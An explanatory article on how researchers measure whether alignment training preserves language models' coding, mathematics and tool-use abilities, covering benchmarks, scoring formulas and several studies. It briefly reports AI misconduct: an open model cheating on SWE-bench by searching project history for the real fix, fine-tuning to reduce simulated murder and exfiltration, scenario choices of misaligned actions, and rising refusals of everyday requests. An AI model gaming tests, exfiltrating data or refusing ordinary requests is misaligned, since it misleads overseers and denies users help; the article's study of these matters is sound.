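# Measuring whether alignment training preserves a language model's capabilities

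## What capability retention means and why it is measured

Capability retention is the extent to which a language model keeps its abilities after a training step. Researchers measure it mainly for alignment training, which is any training intended to make a model behave as its developers want, for example honestly, harmlessly, or in line with a written specification. This training adjusts the same parameters that underlie the model's skill at coding, mathematics and tool use (calling outside functions or programs), so it may make the model worse at them. Researchers usually check for this by running a fixed set of tests, called a capability suite, before and after the training step and comparing the scores. The loss of performance on general tasks that comes with alignment training is called the alignment tax, or in some papers the safety tax.

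### Training stages

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not consistently answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about state governors, executive orders and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. The base model could already supply the fact, and later training changed how it responded.

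Developers use three main methods for that later training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model is trained to imitate example answers, with the same next-token objective as before. In direct preference optimization (DPO), training uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. RL with such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

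Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of one model family's training in *Olmo 3*. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. "Midtraining" followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a stage that extended the length of text the model can handle. The last stages were SFT, DPO and RL, in that order. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, training through the long-text stage took about 47 days and the remaining stages took about nine. The team also released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, so anyone can test the model before and after a given stage.

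Whether any of these methods counts as alignment training depends on its aim. The Olmo team used all three largely to improve mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, wanted a model that acts on its user's stated intentions and on implicit ones, such as not being misled. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A single run can also have several aims. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), alignment-focused data replaced 5% of the mix in a larger RL run. Such a run has no checkpoint from just before the alignment training. The researchers compared their model with a baseline model that had received the same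 amount of computation.

### Benchmarks and the formula for the tax

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. In his 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert shows an item about GDP per capita in the United States in 1850, with four options from about $300 to about $15,000. Other benchmarks require the model to produce work such as a program, which is harder to score. A suite combines several benchmarks. The suite for the finished Olmo models has sixteen, grouped into mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat.

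Scores also depend on how the tester puts the question. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt begins with several solved examples, which give a base model a pattern to continue. A base model can therefore do badly on a zero-shot test of a capability it has, which complicates any comparison with the aligned model trained from it.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as a model's score on a general suite before safety training minus its score on the same suite afterwards. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, spell out the suite score as an average. For K benchmarks, with each score c rescaled to lie between 0 and 1,

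C = (1/K) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K)

and

alignment tax = C(before) − C(after).

They add the condition that the benchmarks must not overlap with the material of the alignment training.

Suppose a model scores 0.80 in mathematics, 0.60 in coding and 0.70 in tool use on a suite of three benchmarks, so C is 0.70. After alignment training, the scores are 0.74, 0.57 and 0.73, so C is 0.68 and the tax is 0.02 (two points). The tax would be the same if every score had fallen by two points, but here the model lost six points in mathematics and gained three in tool use. C also weights the benchmarks equally, a choice that a developer who cares mostly about mathematics would have reason to reject.

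The tax is negative when the average rises, as it did in the 2026 RL run with 5% alignment data. A positive tax alone is not enough to identify the cause. Sun and colleagues study one mechanism, in which safety updates disturb parameters that support older skills, but they also list other possible causes, including poorly curated data, a badly specified objective, miscalibrated refusals, optimizer settings and the sensitivity of the benchmarks.

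### Where the worry came from

In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic measured alignment taxes, the losses in capability that alignment can cause, using a very light intervention. They put a prompt of fourteen sample conversations, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, before the test question. In a variant called context distillation, they trained the model to respond as though the prompt were there. On HumanEval and QuixBugs, two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but noticeably raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, the prompt and the distillation both lowered scores slightly, with no clear dependence on model size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores far more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues cautioned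 that heavier interventions might still reduce capabilities.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a few months later, was a heavier intervention. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The team used the examples for SFT and the rankings to train a reward model, then ran RL against that reward with the PPO algorithm. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons. But RL lowered scores on public language benchmarks, most clearly on SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage), HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a text) and French-to-English translation.

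Ouyang and colleagues partly fixed the problem by mixing pretraining data into RL training. The basic RL objective was the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. They added a third term that rewarded the model for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text, and used eight times as many pretraining examples as RL episodes. The scores below are the ones they report for the 175-billion-parameter models, with HellaSwag accuracy converted to a percentage.

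| Benchmark (measure) | Prompt | GPT-3 | After RL | After RL with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD (F1) | few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP (F1) | few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
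| HellaSwag (accuracy) | zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The HellaSwag score ended above its starting point, and the model recovered most of its loss in translation. On DROP, it regained most of what it had lost when the prompt included solved examples, but only about two of the fourteen points without them. The pretraining data did more than keep the model close to its starting point. On a smaller model, the team tried raising the penalty for drift to a hundred times its default and still did not recover the losses on DROP and SQuAD. Some scores had risen under plain RL. For example, zero-shot accuracy on RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from another, went from 56% to 70%.

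It is less certain how much these losses mattered to users, because the benchmarks that showed them most clearly covered a small part of what customers asked the models to do. Contractors labeled about 18% of customer requests as classification or question answering, and about 57% as open-ended writing or brainstorming.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then applied RLHF to Anthropic's models and tested them on MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, the easy and hard versions of ARC, and TriviaQA. Small models scored lower after RLHF, a loss the team calls a severe tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than their base versions in zero-shot tests on everything but TriviaQA, and about the same in few-shot tests. The team also applied RLHF to models already trained on Python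 code. This lowered the small models' HumanEval scores and raised the large ones', though a good prompt on the code model without RLHF did slightly better.

A gain that appears only in zero-shot tests may come more from a new tendency to answer questions posed without examples than from any new ability. Bai and colleagues also point out that they collected their human feedback with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have suited the data to large models, and that their multiple-choice format favoured large models as well. Their finding of "no tax on large models" is hard to reconcile with InstructGPT, whose 175-billion-parameter version lost substantial performance before the fix. The choice of tests cannot fully explain the disagreement, because HellaSwag was in both suites and scores on it rose in one study and fell in the other.

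### Why developers and researchers measure it

Developers want to know how much capability a model loses in alignment training, a loss known as the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues argue that if aligned models are worse at useful tasks, people have a reason to use unaligned ones, so a technique with a high tax may not be adopted. Measuring the tax also helps developers make decisions within a project. Kim and colleagues choose training data to maximise the gain in alignment minus the tax. They measure the gain as the increase in how often the model assigns the higher probability to the better of two answers. Lambert remarks that developers use benchmark numbers to decide everything from the data mix to which checkpoint to release. For such decisions, a benchmark suite is useful only to the extent that it resembles the work people will give the model.

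Researchers who study behaviour have another reason to measure capability retention, since a damaged model can look like a well-behaved one. A model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph will also write fewer offensive paragraphs. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT model produced the least toxic text of all their models, but its continuations were also the least plausible and the least popular with raters. They suspected that the model was producing very short or degenerate responses.

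*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows how a capability score helps to separate the two explanations. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to reduce its rates of murder and exfiltration (smuggling out information) in simulated scenarios. They also measured its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fine-tuning on the desired trait alone lowered GPQA accuracy too, so the model could have behaved better because it was less capable. When the training data also included Qwen's own answers from the start, the model avoided most of the GPQA loss and misconduct stayed rare. General damage is therefore a poor explanation for the better behavior. But GPQA tests only science, so the result is weaker evidence that the model kept the skills it would need to act in such scenarios.

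A capability suite does not rule out every other explanation for a rise in alignment scores. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* lists two more: the model may refuse more often, or the change in the data mix, rather than the new rewards, may have caused the rise.

Researchers differ over what an evaluation suite must contain, but they mostly do not debate one another, so readers have to infer their positions from how they measure. One view is that a small fixed set of demanding benchmarks is enough if it is run on both the aligned model and a well-matched baseline. Another is that a suite must test many kinds of behaviour, because training can preserve the skills that developers usually check while harming others. A third is that evaluators should compare individual answers instead of average scores, counting the questions the model used to get right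 and now gets wrong separately from those it has newly learned to answer.

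## How coding, mathematics and tool-use tasks are built and scored

Capability suites often include coding, mathematics and tool use because a computer can check the answers without a human or second model judging them. Evaluators usually test these subjects with generative tasks, in which the model must write a program, a worked solution or a tool call instead of picking a listed option. A scoring program then runs the code, compares the final number with the correct one, or compares the tool call with an expected call. The scoring rules don't cover everything, and some scores depend on a model's style as well as its ability.

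### Coding

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote the problems by hand because the public code used for training already contained solutions to many published exercises. Each prompt gives the first line of a function and a short description of what it should do, sometimes with examples. In one problem, the function must add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. One of its examples shows that the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12, since positions count from zero and 5 and 7 therefore qualify. The model writes the rest of the function, and the evaluation program cuts it off when it starts something new, such as another function.

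The program then runs the function in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no harm. Unit tests call the function with known inputs and check the outputs. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Codex, the 12-billion-parameter model Chen and colleagues studied, solved this problem in about 17% of attempts and an easier one, adding 1 to every number in a list, in about 90%.

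Earlier evaluations often compared a program's text with a reference solution, which penalises correct programs written differently. Chen and colleagues checked one such measure, BLEU, and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced a similar benchmark called MBPP, made up of 974 short problems written by crowdworkers. Each has a description, usually one sentence long, and three tests, which the prompt includes. A model could write code that works only for those three cases, but solutions mostly passed further tests too. Ambiguous descriptions were a bigger problem. One asked for a function to count "the number of squares in a rectangle", which has several readings. The team edited or removed faulty items and ended up with 426 checked problems. On 100 problems that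 appear in both versions, the model's score rose from 63% with the original text to 79% with the edited text. Anyone comparing a model before and after training therefore has to use the same version both times.

The reference solutions in MBPP average 6.8 lines, far shorter than the code most professional programming involves. SWE-bench, from 2023, gives the model a whole codebase and a real bug report or feature request from GitHub. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark of this kind, with 1,865 problems from 41 codebases. Its reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files.

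To make an item, Deng and colleagues take the versions of a project from immediately before and after a change. They separate the new tests from the rest of the change, which becomes the reference solution. People then rewrite the original discussion as a problem statement and add a list of requirements. Where necessary, they also specify the function and class names that the tests expect, so that a valid solution doesn't fail for using different names. The model works as an agent inside a container that holds the project and the software needed to run it. It reads files and runs commands over many turns, then submits a patch (a set of edits to the code).

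The scorer runs two groups of tests on the patched project. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old version and pass with the reference solution, so they check whether the patch completes the task. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both with and without the reference solution, so they check that the patch didn't break anything else. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of the same type for less common programming languages, counts an attempt as successful only if it passes every test in both groups.

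A model's score on repository tasks also depends on the harness, the software that feeds the model information and carries out its commands. Deng and colleagues ran every model in a harness called SWE-Agent, with at most 50 turns. They had also tried Agentless, but it handled edits to several files badly and produced low scores. Lambert gives an extreme example from a different benchmark. In one environment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one. Lambert also reports that some agents pass the tests by cheating. One open model searched the project's history for the real fix in 24% of its SWE-bench attempts.

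### Repeated attempts and pass@k

The usual coding score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n attempts per problem, where n is at least k, and counting the number c that pass:

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. When k is 1, the expression in brackets reduces to c/n.

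*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a problem with 200 attempts, of which 50 pass. Pass@1 is 0.25, and the formula puts pass@10 at 0.948. Treating 0.25 as the exact success rate and calculating 1 − 0.75¹⁰ gives 0.944. This simpler method underestimates pass@10 on average, and the error grows with fewer attempts.

Pass@1 does not show how a model's successes are spread across problems. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, while another has a 50% chance of solving each problem on every attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but their pass@10 scores are 0.5 and 0.999. Training that turned the second model into the first would leave it unable to solve half of the problems without changing its pass@1.

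*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) reports a milder version of this in a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics problems. With more passes over the training data, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt (pass@1) generally kept rising, but the share it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked early and then fell sharply because its solutions had become less varied. A suite that reports only pass@1 would have recorded only the improvement.

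The score also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. For one 679-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. Comparing a model before and after training requires using the same temperature both times, though training may change which temperature works best.

### Mathematics and answer extraction

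Cobbe and colleagues also created GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) gives its size as 7,473 training and 1,319 test problems. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. A correct solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, converts that to 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get 6 per person.

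The scorer checks only the final answer. A solution with two errors that happen to cancel gets full marks, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. The written steps still affect the score. When the team trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer without writing out the steps first, accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Alignment training that favours brief replies could therefore lower a mathematics score even if the model could still solve the problems at greater length.

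For stronger models, evaluators use competition problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, an evaluation platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. It includes 30 problems from the 2026 AIME and 33 from the February 2026 HMMT, two contests for strong high-school students. As with GSM8K, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the official one. MathArena also tests written proofs, but most of these need expert graders, which makes them impractical for a suite that developers run after every training step.

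A scoring program has to find the final answer in a model's response before it can check it. Strict extraction accepts the answer only in a set format, for example after the words "The answer is". Flexible extraction searches more widely and might take the last number in the text. If a response to the cookie problem ends "so each person eats 6 cookies", a strict extractor may find nothing and score the response zero, while a flexible one finds the 6. But if the response ends "that makes 6 cookies for each of the 16 people", an extractor that takes the last number will return 16 and mark a correct solution wrong.

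Answer formatting can affect a model's score more than any real change in ability. Lambert cites a finding that a formatting mismatch can take a model's score from 60% to near zero. Training data can cause such a mismatch because collections of mathematics problems use different conventions. One popular collection puts the final answer in a box, and another puts it after "The answer is". Lambert notes that training on both can give worse results than training on either alone.

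In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) used flexible extraction to check for side effects of value training. They trained three models to give low ratings to statements expressing a particular value, such as achievement or security. The training answers were single digits, which could plausibly have changed how the models finished a mathematics solution. GSM8K accuracy, averaged over ten trained versions of each model, went from 80.4% to 80.3% for Falcon3 7B, from 77.8% to 75.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 88.6% to 87.2% for Qwen3 8B. Without strict scores for the same responses, readers cannot tell how much the format changed. Scoring the saved responses both ways would take almost no extra work, and a large gap between the scores would point to a change in format.

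### Tool use

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can turn a request into a correct call to an outside function. If a user asks for the temperature in Oslo in Celsius, and the prompt describes a weather function that takes a city and a unit, the model should call that function with "Oslo" and "Celsius". BFCL scores the call by parsing it into a syntax tree, a structured breakdown of the function name and its arguments, and then checking the name, the required arguments and their values. Differences in spacing therefore do not matter. Because the scorer does not have to run the function, the benchmark can cover thousands of functions.

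Other items offer a choice of functions or require several calls at once. In the "irrelevance" items, none of the functions fits the request, so the correct response is to make no call. *Enemray* (Ahmed, 2026) used a sample of 500 BFCL items, including 100 irrelevance items, so a model that never called a tool would have scored 20%. Alignment training that made a model less likely to call tools could raise its score on irrelevance items and lower it on the rest. The overall score might barely change, but separate scores for each category would show both effects.

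*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on whole conversations with customers about shop orders and airline bookings, rather than on single calls. In one example, a language model plays Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If Davis cannot do both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know the amount for each. The model playing her follows written instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent can look up orders, talk to her and change the database.

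When the conversation ends, the scorer compares the database with the one correct outcome, in which the agent has returned the water bottle to the right credit card and changed nothing else. It also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The reward is

r = r(action) × r(output)

where each part is 0 or 1, so the agent must get both right. The conversation itself can go in many ways. Yao and colleagues made sure that each task had only one correct outcome by running every retail task more than 40 times and reviewing those with low success rates. The check can still miss misconduct along the way. An agent that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would break the shop's rules and receive full marks.

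Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. They estimate it by averaging C(c, k) / C(n, k) over tasks, where c is the number of successes in n attempts. A shop needs its agent to be right every time, so one success in eight tries is of little use. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that a successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools. This resembles technical support, where customers have to change settings on their own phones. Whether scores on single calls predict performance in such long exchanges is a separate question.

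### Written answers and multiple choice

These three kinds of task go well together because all of them have automatic scorers and most require a long stretch of correct output. Cobbe and colleagues point out that one mistake can derail an entire solution. Suppose a solution is 200 tokens long and each token has an independent 99.9% chance of being acceptable. The whole solution is then correct 82% of the time, but only 37% of the time if the chance per token drops to 99.5%. Real errors are not independent, and models can sometimes catch their own mistakes, but this rough calculation shows how slight damage to a model could greatly lower its score. A single BFCL call is much shorter than a program, so its score is less sensitive to such damage.

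Multiple-choice tests often don't require the model to write anything. In the method that Lambert describes as standard for pretraining, the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token, and counts the answer as correct if the correct letter has the highest probability. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But if the probability of the correct letter dropped from 70% to 40% and no other letter overtook it, the score would stay the same. The test would also not detect a decline in the model's ability to carry an argument through several steps.

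Some multiple-choice tests also require the model to write. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, Ahmed had the models reason step by step and then name a letter. This tests more than scoring by letter probabilities does, but the model can still guess, and the scorer again has to extract the answer from the text.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Lambert puts the practical ceiling at 90–95% for most benchmarks, because some official answers are wrong. By late 2026, GSM8K and HumanEval were saturated for the best models. AIME and HMMT were also saturated by May 2026, when *Beyond Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the USA Math Olympiad, a proof contest, and 74% on research-level questions. BFCL's single-call tasks no longer separate the best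 models, but its longer tasks do. Splunk's *Evaluating AI Agents on Tool Calling and Planning*, a software vendor's guide, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 89% on one set of single-turn checks and 77% overall.

Scores on long coding tasks had more room to improve. The best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro was 43.6% in September 2025, though that result is too old to show how well current models perform. *Multi-step SWE* (November 2026) has agents make 5 to 15 changes to one codebase, each building on code they wrote or modified earlier. Agents often pass individual steps but seldom complete a whole task.

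The older benchmarks still work well for small models. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used HumanEval and GSM8K to test what models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had forgotten after training on eight tasks in sequence. In one series of runs, Llama 3 8B scored 0% on HumanEval and 3% on GSM8K after ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters. It scored 28% and 44% after LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and 30% and 52% after the paper's own method.

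Saturation is less of a problem for measuring retention than for ranking models, because a high score can still fall. But a strong model could lose much of its ability on hard problems and still solve every easy one, so a benchmark of easy problems would miss the loss. A benchmark can also be too hard to show a loss. None of the models tested in August 2025 could solve the problems in MathArena's Apex set, so their scores on it could not fall. A retention test is most informative when the baseline model solves a good share of the problems and the set includes some near the limit of its ability.

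### Combining the scores

Ahmed's *Enemray*, published in September 2026, provides an example of a complete suite. Ahmed adapted Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, to Hassaniya, the variety of Arabic spoken in Mauritania. This was language training rather than alignment training, but it raises the same question of what the model kept. Ahmed ran the original and adapted models with the same prompts, selecting the most probable token at every step. For GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, Ahmed reports the new score and the percentage retained, which together give the original scores in the table.

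| Benchmark | Items | Before | After | Points lost | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 500 | 92.0 | 91.2 | 0.8 | 99.1% |
| GSM8K | 500 | 93.6 | 89.4 | 4.2 | 95.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 500 | 68.8 | 62.8 | 6.0 | 91.3% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 88.4 | 74.4 | 14.0 | 84.2% |

The average share retained is 92.5%, but the loss was uneven. Tool calling hardly changed, while the number of coding problems solved fell from 145 to 122. Ahmed suspects that much of the coding loss came from a change in approach. The original model often worked through a problem in code comments before writing the function, while the adapted one tended to write the function straight away. With its reasoning mode switched on, the adapted model scored 87.8% on HumanEval, which supports this explanation. However, the original model scored 88.4% without reasoning mode, so the two figures do not show that the loss had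 disappeared.

The same results look better or worse depending on how one combines them.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score, benchmarks weighted equally | 85.7 before, 79.45 after (6.25 points lost) |
| Average of the four shares retained | 92.5% |
| All 1,664 items pooled | 85.2% correct before, 80.5% after (94.5% retained) |
| Worst benchmark | 84.2% retained (HumanEval) |

Pooling the items gives the most favourable result because HumanEval is the smallest benchmark, with a tenth of the items. Every kind of average also depends on which other benchmarks are in the suite. If Ahmed had added four benchmarks on which the model lost nothing, the average share retained would have been 96.3%, even though the loss in coding would have been the same.

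Ratios make it easier to compare benchmarks with different starting scores, but they can mislead when scores are very low or very high. A five-point drop is half of a 10% score but only about 6% of a 90% score. Guessing also distorts ratios. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that drops from 30% to 25% keeps 83% of its score but now does no better than chance. Near the top of the scale, error rates can be more informative. The adapted model's error rate on GSM8K rose by about two-thirds, from 6.4% to 10.6%, while its error rate on MMLU-Pro rose by about a fifth. By that measure, mathematics declined more than general knowledge, the reverse of what the retained shares suggest.

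*Beyond Benchmarks* estimates a model's missing test scores from other models' results and includes the estimates in its average. This saves money when ranking many models, but it is risky for measuring retention, because a model with damage in one area may not follow the pattern in other models' scores.

A worst-benchmark rule scores a model by its largest loss. Developers can use it as a capability gate, a pass-or-fail rule for rejecting a trained model whose scores fall too far. If the gate required 90% retention, Ahmed's model would fail because of HumanEval, even though its average would pass. Neither gains elsewhere nor additional easy benchmarks could offset the coding loss. However, one noisy result can decide the outcome, and a larger suite is more likely to include at least one benchmark that drops by chance. Developers could reduce this risk by setting a separate limit for each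 benchmark, with more tolerance for small ones like HumanEval, and rerunning any that fail before rejecting the model.

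## The case for a small fixed set of tests

Many researchers check for capability loss with two to eight standard benchmarks, which they run in the same way on every model in a study. The best argument for this practice is that badly disrupting a model's parameters tends to lower its scores on almost any demanding task. In one case, ordinary fine-tuning nearly wiped out Llama 3 8B's scores in both coding and mathematics. Hard mathematics and coding problems also require a model to understand the request, recall facts and plan, so a model that still solves them as well as before is unlikely to have severe general damage.

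A small set also takes less compute to run, which matters when a study involves many models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets each. Including the eight originals, that makes 112 models, so each extra benchmark adds 112 runs. Researchers who choose the tests beforehand also can't pick the ones with the best results afterwards, and readers can compare results across studies that share benchmarks.

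### A matched baseline at OpenAI

In June 2026, OpenAI researchers reported a check of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They tested whether rewarding good behaviour in realistic conversations would improve a model's behaviour in situations unlike its training. A language model wrote the conversations around fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an RL run. The baseline model trained from the same starting point, with equal computation, on the standard mix alone. The model with the alignment data did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53.

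The team then compared the two models on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), HMMT (competition mathematics), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real codebases) and a test of instruction following.

| Test | Baseline | With alignment data | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.715 | 0.762 | +4.7 | +2.2 to +7.1 |
| HMMT 2024–2025 | 0.662 | 0.710 | +4.8 | −1.1 to +10.7 |
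| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.234 | 0.305 | +7.1 | +4.8 to +9.4 |
| Instruction following | 0.164 | 0.176 | +1.2 | −3.5 to +5.9 |

The gains on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro are statistically significant, while the other two are not. The lower ends of the intervals matter most for the claim that alignment training did no serious damage. They suggest that a loss of more than about one point in mathematics, or three and a half points in instruction following, is unlikely.

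The baseline makes this result more informative than a before-and-after comparison. RL often raises mathematics and coding scores, so a model could finish above its starting point even if its alignment data reduced its capabilities. Here both models had the same amount of training, so the difference between them reflects the 5% swap plus any chance variation between runs. The model with alignment data also had 5% less of the standard training, so it could have scored lower even if the new data did no harm.

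The size of the gains is harder to explain. The conversations covered twelve subject areas, including mathematics, scientific research and engineering, so some of them may have taught useful skills directly. Chance may also have contributed, since the comparison used only one model of each kind. The team trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. Its scores on the four tests would help show whether the conversations or the rewards produced the gains, but the team published capability scores only for the main model and the baseline.

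Comparison with a matched baseline can also miss losses that both models share. Suppose the starting model scored 80% on a translation test and both models ended at 70%. The comparison would correctly show no loss from the alignment data, but both models would have become worse at translation. The published scores do not include the starting model, so they cannot show whether the training run as a whole preserved its abilities. They also do not cover factual recall, long documents, languages other than English, or conversations in which the model calls tools on a customer's behalf.

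These four tests also would not detect a change in how often the model declines ordinary requests. The OpenAI team measured this separately and found that refusals in representative everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The model may still have been able to answer those requests, but the users got no answer.

### Alignment data in pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added alignment data much earlier, and their results are less reassuring. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test whether text about AI affects how a model behaves. Their standard model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text from the public DCLM collection, then from 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For other models, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice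 and acts well. These documents made up about 1% of the training data.

In scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option, the standard base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The model trained on the documents from start to finish chose it 9% of the time on the same questions.

After giving all the models the same SFT and DPO, Tice and colleagues ran seven benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. Of the other five, PopQA tests factual knowledge, ARC Easy covers school science, and PIQA tests whether a model can pick which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work. CUTE tests how well a model handles the letters within words, and IFEval tests whether it follows instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. The table gives the scores as percentages. The last three columns are for models that saw the synthetic documents throughout training,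 only during midtraining, or only in a short stage after midtraining.

| Benchmark | Standard data | AI-related text removed | Documents throughout | Documents in midtraining | Documents after midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53 | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC Easy | 85 | 83 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K | 35 | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA | 66 | 65 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
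| PopQA | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| CUTE | 33 | 28 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49 | 48 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

The three models trained with synthetic documents lost between two and four points on average. The team calls these losses minor and "far from catastrophic". It suggests that the losses may partly reflect how heavily DCLM's creators tuned the collection on benchmarks that include MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA. If the original mix was nearly optimal for those tests, adding almost any other text could lower the scores, even if the text did no wider harm.

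The pattern of losses fits this explanation. The model that saw the documents throughout training lost 32 points in total over the seven benchmarks, 29 of them on the four that DCLM's creators had used to tune the collection. However, the other three tests were less likely to show a loss. The PopQA score started at 11%, so it had little room to fall, and SFT trained every model to follow instructions, which could have evened out their IFEval scores. The model without AI-related text is a partial check on the explanation. The team replaced about 9% of its pretraining text with repeats of other DCLM text, and it lost only three points in total on the four tuned benchmarks. But the replacement text came from the same tuned collection. A better control would be a model trained with the same amount of synthetic text on a neutral subject.

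Chance is another possible explanation. The model that saw documents throughout training also received its training data in a different order. Each full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which was too much compute for the team to repeat runs and measure how much scores normally vary.

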